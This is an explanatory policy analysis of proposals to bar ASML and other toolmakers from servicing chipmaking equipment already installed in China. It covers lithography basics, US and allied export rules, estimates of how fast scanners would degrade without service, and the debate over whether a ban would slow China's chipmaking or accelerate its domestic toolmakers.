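# Think-tank analyses of a ban on servicing chipmaking tools in China

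## What does servicing a chipmaking tool involve, and who may still do it in China?

A small number of companies build the machines used in chip factories, known as fabs. ASML of the Netherlands dominates the market for lithography scanners, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply many of the tools that deposit thin films on the wafers, etch those films and measure the results. The United States restricted sales of advanced tools to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands later imposed their own controls.

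Those controls mainly restrict new sales. Chinese fabs still have the tools they bought earlier (their installed base), many of which are recent. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, China bought most of the immersion DUV scanners that ASML sold in 2024. These are the best scanners ASML may sell there. Such machines need constant servicing: maintenance, repair, calibration, spare parts, software updates and engineers' visits. A servicing ban would deny that support to tools already delivered. US officials raised the idea with allies in 2024, and think tanks, industry analysts and members of Congress have debated it since.

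### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers. For each one, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into the scanner. Laser light passes through a mask that carries the layer's pattern, and a column of lenses shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer. The scanner exposes one small field at a time, moving the wafer after each, until it has covered the whole surface. The fab then develops the film, etches the pattern into the material underneath, and starts on the next layer.

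How fine the pattern can be follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. This gives a half-pitch limit of about 36 nm, and in practice fabs reach a little under 40 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which lowers the limit to roughly 10 nm even with a smaller NA of 0.33.

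The Dutch government has never let ASML ship EUV scanners to China. Chinese fabs get finer features out of immersion DUV by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several passes. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the technique critical to the 7 nm chips of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. They include AI chips for Huawei. (The "7 nm" is a name for a generation of chips and does not measure any part of them.)

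Multipatterning depends heavily on overlay, the precision with which one printed pattern lines up with those beneath it. Suppose a fab prints lines 80 nm apart, measured center to center, and then prints a second set in the gaps, so that the lines are 40 nm apart with 20 nm of space between them. If the second set lands 3 nm off, the space is 17 nm on one side of each line and 23 nm on the other. Some variants avoid this error by growing the extra lines on the sidewalls of the first pattern, but the fab still has to cut those lines with further exposures, which must also be aligned.

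Each pass is another chance for misalignment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* says that across dozens of layers, a small gain in overlay stability can raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Overlay depends heavily on the wafer stage, the platform that carries the wafer, including its vibration and thermal drift. A scanner whose overlay has worsened by a nanometre or two may still work well for older chips but no longer be useful for 7 nm production.

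### What the work consists of

Some of the work is done on a schedule. The laser consumes gas and its discharge chamber wears out. The immersion system needs very pure water, filters and seals, and the table that holds the wafers wears with use. Engineers also recalibrate the machine continually by printing test patterns, measuring the errors and loading corrections. Modules such as stages, lens elements, sensors and control electronics need replacing when they fail or degrade, and a new module usually requires another round of alignment. Software applies the corrections, records faults and lets the maker's specialists diagnose them.

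A fab's own engineers usually handle cleaning, filters, gas changes, test wafers and the first attempt to diagnose a fault. They usually call in the maker for work on the stage or the optics, for faults deep in the control software, and for anything that needs the maker's own parts or alignment equipment. This division of work depends on the service contract and the skill of the fab's engineers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, noted in 2023 that equipment exporters typically keep staff on site to help operate the tools.

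Chinese fabs can do more without the maker than this division suggests. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that fabs, including SMIC's, had fitted older ASML scanners with wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems from secondary markets. Some parts came from dismantled machines abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts. The report is good evidence that this work can be done without the maker, but much weaker evidence that it is as good as the maker's, because it gives no overlay or yield figures for the modified machines.

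### What the US rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, restricts both people and goods. A "US person" (a citizen, permanent resident or US company) needs a licence to service equipment in China if the work would assist the production of advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" means roughly the 16/14 nm generation and finer, and memory chips have separate thresholds. The requirement covers even equipment otherwise outside US jurisdiction. For a list of the most advanced tools, the requirement originally applied at every fab in China, whatever the fab made.

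The clause on goods is just as broad. Any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary spare part, needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a Chinese fab for the production of advanced chips. A servicing exception in US export law normally lets companies send replacement parts for equipment they exported lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept that exception for advanced AI chips but not for these fabs. Licence applications face a presumption of denial, except that the bureau reviews them case by case for plants in China that belong to companies from the US or allied countries.

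A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) loosened more of these rules than it tightened. It expressly included installation in servicing, but US persons no longer needed a licence to service the listed tools at fabs that make no advanced chips. The earlier control had covered that work at every fab in China. The Bureau also excluded individual Americans from the US-person rule if they work for companies based in the United States or a closely allied country, with the stated aim of no longer penalising firms for hiring Americans. An American engineer at ASML could therefore work on a scanner in an advanced Chinese fab without breaking that rule. The exclusion helps Applied Materials much less, because the company is itself a US person and remains bound by the rule whichever employees it sends.

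A separate US control forbids helping Chinese companies build chipmaking tools. In response to exporters' questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security said this control does not cover fitting replacement parts to a finished machine. If the machine makes advanced chips, though, the exporter has to check the part against the fab restrictions.

The 2023 rule also extended US controls to ASML's mid-range NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i scanners. US controls usually cover a foreign product only when US-made content exceeds a set share of its value, in most cases 25 percent. The Bureau cut that share to zero for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, and for items specially designed for them, when they are destined for advanced chip production. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country puts the same equipment on its own control list.

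In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added two versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods containing or made with US technology. One covers a list of advanced tools bound for anywhere in China. The other covers a much longer list of tools, parts and accessories, but only for named companies. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, counted sixteen of these companies, including SMIC subsidiaries and fabs tied to Huawei. A foreign tool can fall under either version if it contains even one chip made with US equipment, and nearly every modern tool does.

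Several provisions of the December rule deal with servicing directly:

- A new licence exception lets suppliers sell older equipment to certain restricted fabs that do not make advanced chips. They may not use it to maintain, repair or refurbish advanced tools the fab already owns. One company qualified at the start.
- A supplier must investigate before it services a machine whose export licence history is doubtful, or one that a third party has altered for more advanced work. The same goes for a new customer who wants a service designed for a company now on the US blacklist.
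- Software keys that unlock a machine, or renew the right to use it, fall under the same category of control as the hardware or software they unlock.
- If a building that makes older chips connects physically to one that makes advanced chips, the supplier has to treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise.

The exemptions matter more to allied toolmakers than the rule itself. CSIS counted 33 exempt countries, including Japan and most of the European Union but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. A Dutch or Japanese company still needs a US licence to transfer certain tools from within China to one of the named companies. Rhodium Group pointed out that Washington cannot bind foreign persons the way it binds US persons. It can claim jurisdiction over a part because of the technology inside, but it has no similar claim over a Dutch engineer's labour.

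### What allied law allows

By March 2024, US rules had made it hard for American companies to service tools that Chinese customers already owned, but Dutch and Japanese rules had no similar restriction, Alper and Freifeld reported for Reuters in *US urges allies to bar firms from servicing key chipmaking tools*. That month Alan Estevez, then head of US export controls, asked allies to restrict servicing too. "We're pushing for not servicing of those key components," he told reporters, adding that the governments were still working out which servicing mattered.

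For Japan, that leaves Nikon (which also makes scanners) and Tokyo Electron free to service their installed tools, at least under the rules in early 2024. The Netherlands, by contrast, requires licences for some of what servicing needs. It has controlled the NXT:2000i and later scanners since September 2023. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government would let ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts on its top immersion machines expire at the end of the year.

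In September the government announced a milder measure. It added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its own control list, so ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences on those models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). A few days later the foreign ministry clarified that, for machines already in China, ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for every restricted model, including the two newly listed ones, according to a Reuters story carried by AJOT, *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024). The ministry indicated that it planned no further limits on servicing.

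Dutch law therefore requires a licence where US law comes close to a ban, and the effect depends on how freely the Dutch government grants licences. It is unclear whether the licences in the Bloomberg report lapsed. Servicing evidently did not stop altogether, since Tom's Hardware later described ASML as free to provide basic maintenance in China.

ASML faces two other limits. A US-made part stays under US jurisdiction wherever it is, so ASML needs a US licence to fit one in a scanner that makes advanced chips. This constrains ASML in practice because Cymer, the subsidiary that makes light sources for its scanners, is based in San Diego. ASML also may keep a machine running but may not upgrade it beyond narrow thresholds. The controls define scanners by overlay, so a large enough improvement would turn a permitted machine into a restricted one. Tom's Hardware noted that it is hard to tell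 a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade, especially when a third party does the work.

The result is an uneven set of obligations for companies whose tools often stand in the same building. At a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, the position is roughly this:

| Task | US toolmaker | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's visit | US licence, with a presumption of denial | No US licence if the work involves no US-controlled items |
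| US-made spare part | US licence, with a presumption of denial | The same US licence |
| Spare part made in the Netherlands | US licence, with a presumption of denial | Dutch licence for restricted models |
| Performance upgrade | US licence, with a presumption of denial | Not allowed beyond narrow thresholds |

The present rules thus place most of their burden on American toolmakers, while ASML can still service its scanners, the tools China finds hardest to replace. Later proposals would reduce that difference. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, recommended restricting ASML's servicing of immersion DUV machines already in Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would press allied governments to match US controls. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing*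 (2026) reported that the bill could extend those controls to machines already delivered.

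## How long would the tools keep working without their makers?

The case for restricting ASML's servicing depends on how fast its scanners would deteriorate without it. Most published estimates predict serious trouble within about a year, but little evidence supports them.

### The published estimates

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, a December 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gives the fullest set of figures. It says ASML makes maintenance visits about every six months. It predicts that China's immersion DUV fleet would degrade significantly within a year without this maintenance, but could last up to 30 years with it. The six-month figure comes from one unnamed expert in semiconductor manufacturing, and CNAS gives no data for the other two.

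Fedasiuk and Torres use the same interval in their AEI report, but they cite only CNAS for it, so the two amount to a single estimate. They add that with continued servicing the fleet could run "indefinitely". An earlier version of the six-month figure appears in *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, a Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) analysis that was online by May 2024. It states that equipment for 16/14 nm and finer chips typically needs service at least every six months, a figure that covers chipmaking tools in general, not scanners in particular.

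Other forecasts predict complete failure. In 2024, when the Dutch government seemed about to end ASML's service licences, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that ASML's advanced scanners there might become inoperable the following year. Servicing evidently continued, so the forecast was not tested. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 article from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites unnamed experts who think all the advanced tools would be inoperable within a year. It adds that a tool that stopped working would stay down, because ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at the fabs to calibrate tools, swap parts and prevent faults. If so, the six-month interval can describe only the larger scheduled jobs.

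Analysts who write for investors are vaguer. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* says a ban could degrade the tools already installed "over time". The research firm Bernstein thinks the MATCH Act could freeze maintenance and effectively cap China's advanced capacity, according to AllMind's *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*, a summary on an investment news site. The site also forecasts, without supporting data, that the damage to uptime and yields would unfold over 6 to 18 months. We found no estimate of the tools' lifetime without servicing from Bernstein itself, CSIS, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis or the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank.

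A tool's service interval also doesn't show how long the tool would last without service. A scanner that misses a service may break down and stay down because a part is unavailable, keep working but stand idle for more hours while the fab's engineers look for a fault, or expose wafers at full speed with its patterns slightly out of line. ChinaTalk's experts predict the first of these outcomes, while CNAS's term "degrade" could cover any of them.

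### How many scanners China has

The most detailed count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants tighter controls on lithography exports. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported in October that CTS had counted 343 immersion DUV tools, including 270 ASML scanners that can make 7 nm chips.

WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), a German article on the same analysis, breaks down the total, which covers deliveries since 2012. The 270 ASML scanners in the headline figure are all NXT:1980i machines, and CTS also lists 22 of the later NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. (Those add up to 298, though WinFuture gives 296.) The article does not identify the remaining machines. Because the total counts deliveries, it may overstate how many machines still work, and WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the more capable scanners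 are still running.

CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. No one can check this against ASML's published accounts, but other figures are consistent with it. Fedasiuk and Torres also arrive at about 90 immersion scanners for 2024, by applying CNAS's estimate of China's share (70%) to the 129 that ASML shipped worldwide. For 2025, HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* puts ASML's worldwide shipments at 131, and 89 would be 68% of that. If CTS is right, more than half of China's immersion scanners arrived in those two years. Few of them are likely to wear out from age soon, so the danger is missing parts and lost calibration.

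Other totals differ mostly because they count other things:

- @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, puts the number of advanced scanners in operation at about 350, worth over $25 billion. That is close to the CTS figure, but it would mean that nearly every machine delivered since 2012 still works.
- A figure of about 1,400 covers ASML machines of every type in China, including many that cannot make advanced chips.
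- A claim that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 was simply wrong. ASML told the outlet that a mistranslation was to blame, according to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). The 600 was its target for yearly production capacity worldwide.

If all 343 scanners work today and the fleet shrinks by 10% a year, about 309 will remain after one year, 278 after two and 250 after three. At 50% a year, the numbers are about 172, 86 and 43. Both rates are illustrative, and the published estimates are too imprecise to choose between them. Actual losses would probably be less steady, since stocks of parts could limit them at first and many machines might then fail close together.

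Even 43 scanners could make a lot of advanced chips if they stayed precise. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that 90 scanners could support several million 7 nm-class wafers, far more than Huawei needed for the 800,000 AI accelerators it reportedly shipped in 2025. By the same calculation, 43 could support about half as many. The calculation starts from a theoretical maximum in which the scanners never stop, which no fab achieves. Much of the fleet also makes memory or older chips, and China would have to give up that production to free the scanners. Still, the margin is wide enough that a loss of precision would probably limit advanced production before a shortage of working scanners did.

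### Why advanced chips would suffer first

A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. The dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner, so a small overlay error can ruin the chip on any of roughly 24 to 48 passes. Older chips have far fewer of these passes.

Suppose that a chip works only if every critical pass succeeds, and that each pass fails independently of the others. The overall yield is then the yield of a single pass raised to the power of the number of passes. With 30 passes at 99% each, that is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

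| Yield of each pass | Older chip, 5 critical passes | Advanced chip, 30 critical passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 98% | 90% | 55% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |

When the yield of each pass falls from 99% to 98%, the advanced fab loses about a quarter of its working chips and the older fab loses about one in twenty. Real yields are more complicated, because a drifting scanner spoils several passes in related ways and many chips fail for reasons unrelated to lithography. But the example shows how a scanner can become nearly useless for 7 nm chips years before it stops being useful for simpler ones.

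How long a fab keeps using a worn scanner also depends on what yield it will accept. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than the equivalent at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and has yields as low as 20%. A commercial fab would find that ruinous, but SMIC has carried on. Western engineers who call a scanner unusable may therefore be applying a stricter standard than SMIC would.

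### What happened after American support ended

Chinese fabs have already been through a partial servicing ban. According to American Affairs, the October 2022 rule forced Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to pull their American staff out of Chinese facilities, particularly at SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. If advanced tools generally failed within a year of losing their makers' support, SMIC's American etching, deposition and measuring tools should have been out of use by late 2023.

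Instead, Huawei released a new flagship chip that year, made on SMIC's 7 nm process. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* saw the chip as one sign that the controls were too loose to stop China. Production has continued since. In April 2026, three and a half years after the American withdrawal, Fedasiuk and Torres thought China's scanners could "almost certainly" print the 1.6 million logic dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that Huawei wanted that year.

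The clearest sign of strain came in early 2025, when SMIC had production problems that lasted more than a month in the first quarter. The company said they would cut its second-quarter revenue by up to 6%, Tom's Hardware reported that May in *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*. According to SMIC, an accident during scheduled annual maintenance had disrupted production lines and made its processes less accurate, which lowered yield. SMIC had also found faults while testing newly installed equipment, and correcting them caused further swings in yield.

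Tom's Hardware offered explanations that SMIC had not. American toolmakers have withdrawn their support, so SMIC's engineers do some of the maintenance without formal qualifications, which makes accidents more likely. Toolmakers normally assemble and test a new machine at their own plant before shipping it, but they can skip that stage when they rush a delivery.

The first explanation is plausible but unproven. The article does not say which fab had the accident or whose tools were involved, and maintenance accidents also happen in fabs with full support. The second is unrelated to servicing old machines. Either way, the damage was modest. Six percent of SMIC's $2.25 billion first-quarter revenue is about $135 million, and the company diverted another $30–75 million from research to fix the new tools. Its factories ran at almost 90% of capacity, more than in the previous quarter.

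This record is evidence against the idea that tools stop working soon after their makers leave, but it is weaker evidence about scanners. ASML kept servicing its machines throughout, and McGuire (2025) told Congress that such allied support helped China maintain the advanced tools it already owned. Chinese fabs also kept buying foreign tools. CNAS notes that Chinese firms spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* estimated that Huawei's network of fabs alone would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year. Purchases on that scale could have hidden considerable decline in the older machines.

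Scanners are also harder to replace. Chinese companies now sell etching and deposition tools in large numbers, but they planned to build only about five immersion scanners in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A fab may be able to replace a failed American etcher with a Chinese one, but it mostly has to repair a failed ASML scanner or do without. On this evidence, a gradual loss of precision and uptime looks more likely than a general stop within a year, though no one knows how fast the decline would be.

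### What could keep the fleet running longer

Chinese fabs have had since 2024 to prepare for a ban. The House Select Committee on the CCP found evidence that Chinese firms were stockpiling tools, and Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* reported in September 2026 that the hoarded ASML machines should be enough for several years of expansion. Any scanner bought before it was needed could replace a worn one or supply parts for it. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* suggests that fabs may also stockpile spare parts before a ban takes effect.

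Nobody outside the fabs seems to know how many spare parts they hold. They may have started with few, because ASML keeps much of the stock for its customers. According to ASML's *Customer Support* page, the company stores spare parts close to customers' machines and meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. A fab with that service has little reason to keep a large stock of its own. A stockpile also covers only the failures the fab expected, and one missing sensor can idle an otherwise working scanner.

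Fabs could strip some scanners to repair others, which is easier because nearly four in five of the machines in the CTS count are the same model. A fab that gave up one scanner in ten each year for parts, and kept the rest precise, would be on the slower path in the first illustration. Stripping works best for parts that fail at random and does little for parts that wear at a steady rate, because the donor's parts will be about as worn as the ones they replace. The scanners also belong to several companies, which would have to agree on whose machines to strip.

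Independent repairers are already using secondhand parts, and Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* adds that fabs are increasingly turning to reverse engineering. ASML argues that others would take over its servicing if it had to leave. TrendForce is more doubtful, because outside repairers may struggle to replace precision parts, proprietary software and the associated settings. Diagnosing faults may also be difficult because, according to @lithos_graphein, the scanners generate machine data that even the fabs cannot see. CNAS says that China has a limited number of top lithography engineers, and that those who maintain old scanners are not available to develop new ones.

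The easiest way to keep the fleet useful for longer may be to change what each scanner does. Most of the 80-odd steps in a 7 nm chip are not critical, so an advanced fab can keep its most precise scanners for the layers that need them and use worn ones for the rest. A scanner too worn even for those layers can be swapped for a better-kept one from a fab that makes older chips. CTS already raises concerns about scanners moving from older to advanced production. To move a scanner, engineers have to take it apart, rebuild it and align it again, usually with ASML's help. Much would depend on the ban's scope. If it covered only advanced fabs, ASML would go on maintaining the scanners in older fabs, which would remain available as replacements.

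## Would a ban slow China's chipmaking or speed up its own tools?

A ban could slow China's chipmaking first and speed up its own tools later. Chinese fabs would feel the loss of ASML's engineers as soon as scanners began to drift or break down, while Chinese toolmakers would need years to turn any advantage into reliable machines. Analysts disagree mainly about the second effect. Some think ASML's servicing helps China develop its own scanners, while others think it keeps Chinese fabs from using them.

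### The case that a ban slows China

A common objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own tools. CNAS replies that Beijing has pursued a self-sufficient AI industry for more than a decade, and that new restrictions would not change that goal but could make it harder to reach. Without ASML, China would have to divide its few top lithography engineers between maintaining old scanners and developing new ones. Two of the three authors are at CNAS and the third is at the Heritage Foundation, another Washington think tank. They favour tighter controls and accept that ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would lose business.

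Some evidence suggests that skilled people are the scarcest resource. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The survey had only seven respondents, who rated talent as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to inspection machines combined.

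CNAS does not say how many such engineers China has, or to what extent the same people could do both jobs. China's EUV project reportedly has about 100 recent graduates reverse-engineering components, which suggests that it can train newcomers for some of the work. The two jobs also compete less if engineers can use what they learn from repairs in a new design. Still, they would probably compete for engineers in the first year or two of a ban, when fabs would need every experienced engineer they could find.

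In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Chiu (2026) goes further, arguing that continued servicing by US and allied companies speeds up the development of China's new immersion scanners, which are not yet ready for production. ASML does not service its rivals' machines, so the servicing most plausibly helps indirectly, through the fabs where new scanners must be shown to work.

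A toolmaker improves a scanner by running real wafers through it, measuring the errors and changing the machine. Those wafers also pass through deposition, etching and measuring tools, many of them foreign. If these tools are in poor condition, engineers will struggle to tell whether the new scanner or something else caused a fault. The AI Futures Project lists this difficulty among the factors that could slow China. A fab would also probably try the new scanner on a few layers and print the rest on ASML machines. If the ASML machines drift, it becomes hard to judge the new scanner's overlay, meaning how well its layers line up with the others.

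Servicing also spreads knowledge. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen notes that the big toolmakers train customers to get the most out of their equipment. Industry sources told him that before October 2022, the toolmakers sometimes also did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients.

But servicing also gives fabs less reason to try a Chinese scanner. The AI Futures Project says an ASML machine is overwhelmingly the best economic choice wherever a Chinese company can use one, because its yield and throughput are higher. It quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared" to switch on a domestic scanner in a fab. A ban would therefore make Chinese scanners easier to sell, though it would also make them harder to test.

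### The case that a ban backfires

@lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous engineer behind the website LithoWar, expects a ban to do more to speed up China's own tools than to slow its chipmaking. The engineer argues that the MATCH Act would "unlock" lithography for Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company that is reportedly building China's first immersion scanners. With ASML gone, Aishengna could service some 350 ASML machines and copy them part by part. The engineer thinks the data from these machines would be even more valuable than the parts, because ASML uses it to improve its designs. With that data, a Chinese company could build the scanners that the US now keeps out of China, and export controls would become irrelevant.

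The engineer also sees no need to hurry. As long as China can buy some ASML scanners, its fabs have little reason to help a local rival improve, and the chips they make with those scanners will gradually become obsolete. The main example is Nikon, which still cannot get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though, according to the engineer, they are as good as ASML's.

The conclusion would suit ASML. Because the author is anonymous, readers cannot check whether the author has a financial interest in ASML or its suppliers, or has the claimed 30 years of experience.

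Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, which earns money from this servicing, makes a similar argument. At an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026, he said that refusing to supply a technology altogether drives customers to develop their own. 王 (2026) covered his remarks for the Chinese news site Guancha in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*. Fouquet said that if ASML left Chinese fabs, someone else would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand, and ASML would no longer know their condition and would lose "control" of them. He added that this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that the fabs kept running without the toolmakers' support.

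The last point fits what happened after American toolmakers withdrew in 2022. It also weakens the case for a ban in a different way from LithoWar's warning, because if others can service the scanners well, a ban would do little to slow chip production.

The value of ASML's "control" is harder to judge. Engineers who visit a scanner regularly may notice that someone has altered or moved it. But Tom's Hardware described independent engineers fitting new stages and optics to ASML scanners while ASML was still allowed to maintain its machines in China, so the company's presence evidently did not prevent this.

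### What an abandoned scanner would teach

Chinese companies can already take ASML scanners apart. The AI Futures Project notes that China can still import less advanced DUV machines and owns many better ones from before the restrictions. China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines, and the graduates on that project earn bonuses for reassembling components. Chinese efforts have also drawn on former ASML employees, and hackers from China have broken into ASML's systems more than once. LithoWar therefore exaggerates, at least on hardware, when it describes the fleet as something Aishengna "can't get today".

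A ban would give Chinese fabs less to lose by dismantling scanners to learn how they work. An immersion scanner costs nearly $90 million, according to Bloomberg figures in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). A fab that takes apart a working scanner loses its output and may also put its relationship with ASML at risk. After a ban, ASML would have no support left to withdraw, and fabs could study any machine that had permanently failed without losing output. Engineers would soon learn little from dismantling more scanners, though, because most of the fleet is a single model, the NXT:1980i.

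Machine data becomes more useful as the number of machines grows. Logs collected over years from hundreds of scanners can show engineers what they can't learn by dismantling a machine, such as which parts fail first, how the stages drift as they warm up and which corrections work.

Even so, ASML's departure would not by itself make hidden data readable. A new service company would have to get past the control software or fit its own sensors while trying to keep the machines in production. Whether it could do that is probably the most important technical question in LithoWar's argument, and there is little public evidence either way.

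Other researchers doubt that physical access to a machine is enough to copy it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that an EUV scanner had reached China, which ASML denied. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that such a machine could help China learn about components faster and reveal some design choices. They also concluded that it could not give China all the knowledge needed to make the parts work together, experience from years of trial and error, relationships with suppliers, or the ability to maintain the machines.

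Their argument concerns EUV, which is much harder than immersion DUV, and China has at most a few EUV machines. But it has hundreds of DUV scanners, which its engineers would have to learn to maintain under a servicing ban. The ban would also create demand for Chinese spare parts. Something similar has happened with other tools. YMTC has increasingly worked with Chinese toolmakers to get replacement parts and help them develop their technology, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS report by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich.

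The hardest parts would remain hard. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* describes the gaps:

- **Lenses:** Carl Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983. A dismantled lens shows engineers its shape, but not how to polish and mount the next one equally well.
- **Lasers:** Three foreign companies have more than 80% of the market. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm tools, generations behind what a 28 nm immersion scanner needs.
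- **Light-sensitive film:** Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion scanners use.
- **Coating and developing machines:** Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market in 2022. China's Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class and is working towards 14 nm.

A servicing ban might help Chinese laser makers most. Laser chambers wear out regularly, so hundreds of scanners would need new chambers soon after foreign suppliers left. Some demand for Chinese replacements already exists because US rules restrict American laser parts for advanced fabs.

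Nikon's record suggests that the main barrier may be finding customers. Nikon can build immersion scanners, but it sold only 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML had 98.7% of the market in 2024. Fabs have tuned their processes to ASML's machines, so changing supplier puts yield at risk. A ban would give Chinese fabs a reason to take that risk, and Aishengna would gain the customers it needs to improve its machines. This is a better argument that a ban would backfire than the fear of copied parts. But it applies even more to a ban on new sales, and the MATCH Act would restrict both sales and servicing.

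### What earlier controls did for Chinese toolmakers

CSIS has published two analyses that seem to reach opposite conclusions. Allen finds that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the US tried to withhold them. A 2006 state plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese toolmakers, which included supplying half of all 90 nm lithography machines before 2020 and producing immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and did very well in electric cars, industries where the US applied no such controls.

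Allen does think the controls made China more determined. After the US cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, YMTC began to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time before any significant US controls applied to the company. But determination alone is not enough to replace foreign tools. Research spending by eight Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Growth may have slowed because the 2022 controls cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise, or because fabs were stockpiling foreign tools and so needed fewer Chinese ones.

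Reinsch and colleagues argue that US controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools. They point to a sharp change after October 2022, with the share of tools from Chinese makers rising from 21% in 2022 to 40% in 2023. Chinese companies also won 47% of machinery tenders from the country's foundries between January and August 2023. Some toolmakers told them that officials were making fabs buy most of their equipment from an approved list of Chinese suppliers, even where quality was lower.

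RAND, a research institute, supported Allen's paper. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that lose sales because of the controls, paid for the report by Reinsch and colleagues. Reinsch also reviewed a draft of Allen's paper.

Their figures are also hard to compare. Allen puts Chinese suppliers' share of equipment purchases in China at 9.6% in 2023, less than a quarter of the 40% in the other report. Allen's figure is a share of the dollars spent by all customers operating in China, which may include foreign-owned plants. The 40% is a share of tools, which would be higher than a share of spending if Chinese companies mostly sell cheaper tools. Allen also cites a 15% estimate from Bernstein. Chinese suppliers' rapid growth is well established, but the size of their share remains uncertain.

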